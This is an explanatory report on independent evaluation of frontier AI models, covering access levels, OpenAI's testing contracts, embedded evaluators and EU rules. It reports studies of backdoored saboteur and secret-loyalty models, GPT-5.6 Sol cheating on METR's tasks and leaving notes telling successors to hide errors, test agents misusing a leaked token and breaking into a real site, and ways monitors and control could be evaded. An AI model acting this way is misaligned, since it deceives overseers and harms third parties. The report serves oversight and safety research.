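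An outside tester might not have managed this so quickly. The saboteurs mostly targeted work at Anthropic, which an employee knows how to imitate. In one published example, the model mentions its hidden goal of sabotage in its reasoning, which a tester who sees only final answers would have missed. But the saboteurs also misbehaved in some ordinary coding tasks, so an outsider with time to read transcripts would have had a chance of catching them.

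### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger gave black-box testers a much harder problem. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to encourage extreme acts such as political violence, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. When these conditions were met, the models did this about 70% of the time. In similar conversations where a condition was missing, they did it at most once in 40. On everyday conversations, they were almost indistinguishable from the original Qwen.

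The researchers tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and user sampling, with 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that set off the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician's name | 17% |

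Thirty replies without a detection can rule out only rates above about 10% for a single combination, but there were no detections with any technique or model. Petri's automated audits also couldn't distinguish the altered models from the originals at the first three levels. When the researchers told Petri both the name and the conditions, the altered models misbehaved in 40% to 50% of conversations. The smallest unaltered model misbehaved in 70%, so testers would have had to compare even a hit with the original model.

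An auditor could test every pairing from a list of politicians and possible conditions. With 50 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call a search over even a moderately broad list prohibitive. For a tester with a fast API, it might only be expensive, but it would still fail if the right politician wasn't on the list.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, three got the top rating, and one of those was poisoned. These numbers are small, and a more careful attacker might write training data that passes such a check. Even so, finding a single poisoned conversation would give an auditor the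 politician's name, which questioning had not produced.

These black-box methods failed on these models, which were small by 2026 standards. Lamerton and Roger didn't test white-box methods, so their results don't show whether access to the weights would have solved the problem.

### Which access to ask for

The case for deeper access is strongest for behaviours that queries are unlikely to trigger, because a tester who can read the training data or examine the model's activations doesn't have to guess the right prompt. Deeper access also helps testers find the cause of a behaviour. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the error was obvious from the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the model's activations and found that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to faulty training examples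 that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Their tool also showed models suspecting that they were being tested without saying so, which a tester can't see from the replies alone.

A counterargument is that most faults aren't so well hidden. In the largest comparison, black-box tools found more planted behaviours than white-box tools, and a person reading transcripts caught three saboteurs in two hours. Black-box access also costs less to provide and doesn't put the weights at risk of theft, so a developer can offer it to many more testers. Several independent teams with good query access may well find more everyday faults than one team with the weights.

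Each argument is right about a different kind of fault. More queries and more people to read the answers would probably help most in detecting systematic bias or careless sabotage. For a narrow loyalty or a hidden ability, the evidence favours access to training data and permission to train the model.

A developer could provide much of this without handing over the weights. It could let testers search the training data on its own computers, fine-tune a private copy through an API, and use prefilling and raw text completion. Prefilling can also get harmful answers from a model that would otherwise refuse, so a developer has good reason to restrict it to vetted testers.

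## OpenAI's contracts for testing before release

Testing contracts are usually confidential, but in November 2025 OpenAI published what it called "illustrative" excerpts from its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts seem to come from at least two contracts, because the tester is "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another. A given tester may therefore have agreed to only some of these clauses.

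### What testers may publish

In the Supplier excerpts, "work product" means whatever the tester creates or discovers on the job. The tester may use it non-commercially for research, academic publications and teaching, but can't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. The tester must also submit the material to OpenAI and get its written approval before "any publication or disclosure". On a plain reading, that requirement covers a private warning to another AI company as well as a published paper.

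The agreement's broad definition of confidential information covers what the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products and research, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester given only a few days or a small quota of queries may therefore need permission to say so.

Unreleased models and their outputs are confidential too, and so is any work product that came from using them. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the date when the tester proposes to publish. The definition also covers individual "versions and snapshots". For example, a tester might find a flaw in a May snapshot, which OpenAI then fixes, releasing a June snapshot instead. The May snapshot was never public, so the replies that show the flaw stay confidential even after the launch.

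The Researcher excerpt is looser and lets testers publish noncommercial research without approval if the results come from a version that anyone can use. For most other information, the duty of confidence ends after two years, though trade secrets stay protected. Two years is a long time in this field, where METR published its reports on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol only 14 months apart.

OpenAI described its practice similarly in its answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. Evaluators who independently test a deployed model can publish without OpenAI's approval, but they need approval to publish results from before release, when a public warning would be most useful. OpenAI also makes the final decision about what goes into its system cards, although it shows testers its summaries of their work first.

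### OpenAI's right to refuse

OpenAI says it reviews publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy", but the approval clause isn't limited to those purposes. The excerpts include no grounds for refusal, deadline for an answer or right of appeal. Under these clauses alone, OpenAI could refuse permission because a report was embarrassing. Even a review for accuracy could lead to disputes, since a tester and a developer can disagree in good faith about whether a model deceived its user or misunderstood the task.

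METR's experience suggests that OpenAI has used this right more narrowly than the wording allows. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and that this wasn't true of any other report on METR's website. The same condition applied to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety (METR, 2026). METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone.

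This is good evidence about one report, but it can't show how often OpenAI blocks reports. METR's statement went through the same review, and a report that OpenAI had blocked would not be public. METR points out that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

Some review is reasonable, and METR sees value in developers being able to share technical details with testers in confidence. But a contract could protect such information without giving the developer an open-ended veto. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research on a November 2026 agreement under which OpenAI can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

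### The access OpenAI gives

By default, OpenAI gives testers models that it intends to make public or considers ready for production. OpenAI gives them deeper access when it thinks the evaluation calls for it. For GPT-5, this included early checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own test results, and versions with fewer safeguards. Testers working on cybersecurity and biology tried the models with and without safety measures. Several other organisations could read the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI says helped them identify sandbagging and scheming that they might have missed from the answers alone. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo have used this kind of access since GPT-5.

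In its survey answers about o3, OpenAI reported that outside testers had the ordinary API, an API with the safety filters off, and a helpful-only or base model (a base model has had no training to refuse harmful requests). OpenAI did not tick the options for unrestricted fine-tuning or direct access to weights and activations. The testers therefore seem not to have been allowed to train the model, the kind of access that Taylor and colleagues found most useful against sandbagging.

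According to OpenAI's survey answers, the longest continuous access any o3 tester had was between two and three weeks. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap. Some rivals offered less. xAI said in the same survey that it had commissioned no such outside tests before release.

Some outsiders review OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with the model. It then shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks, changed the training process in response to some of their comments, and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI argues, plausibly, that few outside organisations have the infrastructure for such an experiment. But a reviewer who sees only the developer's results can't discover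 a problem that the experiment didn't trigger.

### When the tested version isn't the released version

After outsiders test an early checkpoint, OpenAI may train the model further, which can remove a flaw, add an ability or change what the model refuses. The filters, system prompt and tools may also change before launch, so test results, whether worrying or reassuring, may not apply to the released system.

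With o3, testers worked on both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This is sensible if each result in the reports is clearly matched to a version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested an early version of o3's safeguards, and any findings would need retesting once the safeguards were finished.

AISI couldn't fully carry out a second test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around the safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers in its own programme had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak of this type. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration.

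Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix. This is a little harsh because OpenAI cited outside testers, although it had chosen them and reported their results itself. AISI was better placed to check the fix. It had already built software that carried the attack through long conversations, so repeating the attack might have taken hours instead of days. A good retest would also try variations of the attack, since a company can block one jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness.

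Published scores also may not show which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks that plant malicious instructions in material the model reads. The estimated chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, but readers can't tell from that description whether customers received the same checkpoint. OpenAI also warns in the system card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Nearly three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on health questions because it had misconfigured its tests.

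Testers could address much of this by repeating their tests on launch day through the public API. According to OpenAI's survey answer, they could publish those results without approval. But publicly comparing them with the pre-release results would probably still need permission, because the earlier results came from a version OpenAI had not released.

### Too little time with o3

On 16 April 2025, METR published what it called a preliminary evaluation of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

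The results were therefore better evidence of what o3 could do than of what it couldn't. A model that completes a task with a simple scaffold clearly has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold. The playbook that OpenAI published a year later shows how much the test setup can affect results. When AISI raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI now gives testers guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent.

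### More access to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much better access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and shared reports of incidents from its internal use of the model. Testing the final checkpoint removed one of the main doubts about earlier tests, though METR used an API rather than the consumer app.

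METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

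| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

How a tester scores cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, and its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is probably above 16 hours. If the tester drops the four cheating attempts, the model has solved three of six, or 50%, which puts the horizon at about 16 hours.

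Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

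METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The choice between them also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times the lowest, whereas excluding successes that came from cheating only roughly halved METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to about 6.

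Seeing the chain of thought can help a tester recognise cheating, but more access to the model couldn't settle how to score it. METR would probably have learned more from clearer rules and tasks with fewer exploitable bugs. It believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Fixing these problems takes time and a chance to rerun the tests.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this, its main conclusion about risk, on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks.

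METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. That inference is fairly weak, since a company that catches clumsy misbehaviour could still miss careful misbehaviour. METR acknowledged this, saying it might worry more if future models appeared better behaved, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It said ordinary testing before release can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

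### Security rules after two incidents

Models with fewer safeguards are useful to testers but can do damage. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two outside tests that had gone wrong in July. These tests were separate from the attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In one of the tests, AISI told AI agents to attack a set of simulated networks. It switched off the model's cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a real attacker would. But it didn't explicitly tell them what they were allowed to do online. AISI found 19 events that went beyond the permitted test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, although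 the setup didn't work. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August.

Irregular, a security company, ran the second test. Its staff told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified those affected.

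OpenAI responded by promising to review how it agrees on the scope of outside testing, when it permits internet access or fewer safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test. Three days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company would give testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. Neither post sets a binding new requirement for outside testers.

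OpenAI now requires stronger isolation when its own research systems run code written by a model, and it says that meeting the new standards caused great cost and delays. Outside testers have far fewer engineers, so similar rules could take up much of the short time they get with a model. Tighter isolation could also make some tests less realistic. Cutting off internet access would have prevented AISI's incident, but it would also have given AISI's agents fewer tools than a real attacker has.

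The closest thing to a tester's account of conditions that summer comes from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. In The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they report that OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and issued them devices that never left the building. The visit began two weeks before OpenAI announced its review, so these conditions aren't evidence of what the review changed. The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

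## Outside evaluators placed inside OpenAI in November 2026

METR and Redwood's three-week visit to OpenAI was a trial. Before it became public, the heads of two companies had promised to go much further. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

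At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the accord's pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and this clause requires much less than Altman had promised, since a company could arguably meet it by paying an auditor to read its documents for a week.

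### The case against testing only the finished model

Outside testers have usually worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks depend on how the company manages a model, including whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

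Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that two incidents OpenAI disclosed in July involved internal models that the public never had. A test of the version about to go on sale would have come too late or examined a different model.

A test of the final checkpoint did reveal GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to cheat. A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, METR caught the model cheating on METR's tasks. A version of the same model took part in the attack, which was also an attempt to cheat on a test. But the test of the final checkpoint couldn't show what a large group of agents would do on OpenAI's own computers, or how long OpenAI would take to notice.

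In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, and that the evaluator try to verify or disprove them and report the result publicly. Apollo borrows much of this from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls it a minimal starting point. It also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

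A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
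- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

The claim about internal use is probably the hardest to establish, because a single clear case would disprove it and any sample could miss that case. By the 3/p rule, an evaluator who reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no subversion can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, agents that complete a million tasks a month (an invented figure) could still make about 1,000 attempts. These figures hold only if the evaluator would recognise subversion on reading it.

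### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the assessors would get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the staff responsible.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. That is a long time for outside testing. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to.

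Apollo's team will assess OpenAI's versions of the four claims in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of when staff intervened in training. Apollo can also examine the monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, also lists reward records and any available reasoning from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks.

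UA.News mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions telling future versions to hide errors from users. Testers with only the released model could check whether it still does this, but they would need the checkpoints and reward records to look for when it started and whether the scoring had encouraged it.

Apollo had written that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but OpenAI's version of this last claim is that it "would be detectable". The difference could matter because reasoning could be readable in a log that nobody checks. OpenAI says Apollo will also assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour, so the weaker wording may be harmless, but Apollo's report should treat whether the reasoning is detectable as a separate question from whether the safeguards would detect it.

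METR's main task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and see what the monitors reported. OpenAI chooses the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can refine its searches and experiments as it learns more. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

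Transluce has a narrower job. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the later stages of training, to see what they miss and how to improve them. This work could be useful long after Apollo's four-month visit, because OpenAI can rerun a better test on every future model.

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal shows some independence, but finding faults for OpenAI to fix is a different service from telling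 the public whether OpenAI is safe.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the other three claims. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. A stricter rule applies to information Apollo learns by talking to employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests that it is correct or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

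An invented finding illustrates how the rules would apply. Apollo is reading the reward records of a coding run. In 300 of 10,000 attempts, the model switched off a logging tool and still got full marks because the scoring program never checked for this. An authorised engineer then tells Apollo that the team noticed the problem in March and continued the run.

1. Apollo can report its conclusion that training rewarded subversion. OpenAI can't ask for its removal just because it is embarrassing.
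2. OpenAI can ask Apollo to take out the scoring rule, the name of the tool and perhaps the figure of 300, on the ground that they are confidential. Apollo can tell readers that it has removed evidence and that they now have to take more of the conclusion on trust.
3. Apollo can't publish the engineer's remark on the engineer's word alone. If it finds a ticket from March describing the problem, it has independent proof and can report the delay, though OpenAI may want parts of the ticket redacted.
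4. If Apollo finds no ticket, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that it declined. How precisely it could describe the subject is a harder question, because a detailed description would amount to publishing the remark.

These terms are much better for the public than those in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which required written approval for any publication and did not say on what grounds it could be refused. They also improve on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

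But the ban on suppressing unfavourable findings protects conclusions better than the evidence behind them. Details of how a leading company trains its models are almost always confidential, so OpenAI can usually cite confidentiality to withhold evidence that would embarrass it. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past dealings on the same problem: information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Apollo Research had argued earlier that a third party could examine sensitive material and report only the conclusion. This would keep the developer's secrets and make its claims more credible, but only as far as readers trust Apollo.

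There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule, since an employee may be mistaken or may pass on a rumour about another team. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to show OpenAI the statement. If only a few authorised people knew about the matter, OpenAI could probably guess who had talked, and an employee who realises this may say less.

### Does scoped access keep the promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can suggest names. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. UA.News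 reports that OpenAI will limit access to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not because the material would make it look bad.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can use a process to get statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims.

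Limiting each team to the access its question requires helps protect companies' secrets. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo has argued that outside assessors should spread their research effort across several developers. Evaluators get better with experience at many companies, but a leak from them also becomes more damaging.

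The critics are right, though, that this falls short of what Altman promised. Evaluators who can speak only to approved staff and have no Slack hardly have employee access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, although he welcomes the programme and its choice of partners. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

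The narrow scope will probably matter least to METR, which can search a defined set of records as it likes. It matters more for problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Von Arx said that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, but talking only to approved people, chosen with known questions in mind, is a poor way to do that. Messages between staff would also help evaluators tell an unauthorised change from an undisclosed one, since people often discuss a decision informally before anyone files a ticket.

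The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a tougher standard. It calls for several evaluators with different expertise, which OpenAI has provided. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the company. Apollo's terms fall somewhat short on editorial control, because OpenAI can limit the evidence readers see. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which also signed with OpenAI, chairs the forum.

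Evaluators may accept less than they want because they have little to bargain with. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", since no law requires them to admit outside evaluators. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed a milder pressure to stay on good terms with them because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free.

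### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, about six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. For that investigation, OpenAI had let METR staff and a Redwood employee work from its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

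OpenAI said it had found that the three staff members mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the allegations included work with an external organisation that evaluates models. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used Signal's disappearing messages with the researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

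In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from outside oversight.

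OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages would help someone leak designs, but many people use them out of habit. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the further breach was. It may be keeping a personnel matter private, or its case may be weak. OpenAI signed with METR in November, so the fear that it would retreat from METR completely turned out to be wrong.

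It is harder to rule out that employees will choose to tell evaluators less. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expected the dismissals to discourage people from speaking, whatever the truth behind them. An engineer deciding what to tell Apollo knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders. The list of approved employees could help because it makes clear who may talk, but it doesn't help an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something worrying.

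### What Anthropic did with its pledge

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for it directly and that the two companies had already set up a joint business group. This is the sort of commercial tie that the open letter says an embedded evaluator shouldn't have.

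The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger and puts METR in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is working under those terms on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks.

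| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Access | Material relevant to four agreed claims | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have |
| Off limits | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| Conversations with staff | Approved employees, others only after involving OpenAI | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
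| Redactions | Confidential information, including evidence | Narrowly defined categories |
| Response to a redaction | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions | METR can publicly question whether it was justified |

METR's terms at Anthropic are better on almost every point and much closer to what both companies promised in September. Pressure may partly explain this. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

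Even so, excluding model architecture leaves a serious gap. Today's evaluators rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, and the dismissed OpenAI researchers had warned that new designs could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't see the architecture has to judge from the model's outputs whether its written reasoning still reflects what it is doing. Apollo may have the same difficulty checking the claim about detectable reasoning, because OpenAI can withhold intellectual property from it.

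### Who is watching ChatGPT?

OpenAI said its first assessments focus on "models during training and internal use". Apollo's work will include some public models, but it concerns subversion. METR's work covers a training run, Goodfire's covers model internals, and Transluce's covers OpenAI's own tests. None of the four is assigned to check that ChatGPT serves the model that outsiders tested, or that someone approved the latest edit to its system prompt.

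If an OpenAI employee changed ChatGPT's instructions at three in the morning, as someone at xAI did with Grok, the new assessors would probably find out the same way the public would. They are much better placed to find a hidden objective introduced during training, because they can read training data and query earlier checkpoints.

OpenAI has a good reason to start with training and internal use, because the summer's incidents happened there. Work on internal systems can also turn up flaws in products. In their pilot review of internal monitoring, METR and Redwood found a possible way for Codex to bypass its security limits and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

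Anthropic's agreement with METR could let METR examine more of the live product, because it covers the company's risks, incidents and practices. But METR can't see customer data, so it would have to judge the product mostly from internal records and its own test accounts.

Apollo's format would suit the live product quite well. OpenAI could add a claim that, over a stated period, nobody had changed ChatGPT's instructions, filters or routing without approval, and let an assessor compare the deployment logs with the approval records. The assessor wouldn't need customer conversations or the model's architecture, which removes two of the companies' main reasons for refusing.

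## The access that European rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to sign their agreements. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model without the company's consent. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, in which they promise to give independent evaluators access. University researchers and non-profits have only the promises in the Code unless the Commission appoints them as experts.

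### What the Commission can demand

The current wording of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model for two reasons. It can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause), but only in models that the Act classes as having such risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations does.

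Before requesting access, the AI Office must consult the Board, which represents the member states, and may question the company about its internal testing and safeguards. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. A researcher who notices a suspicious change in a chatbot can't demand anything under Article 92, but could send the evidence to the AI Office and hope that it acts.

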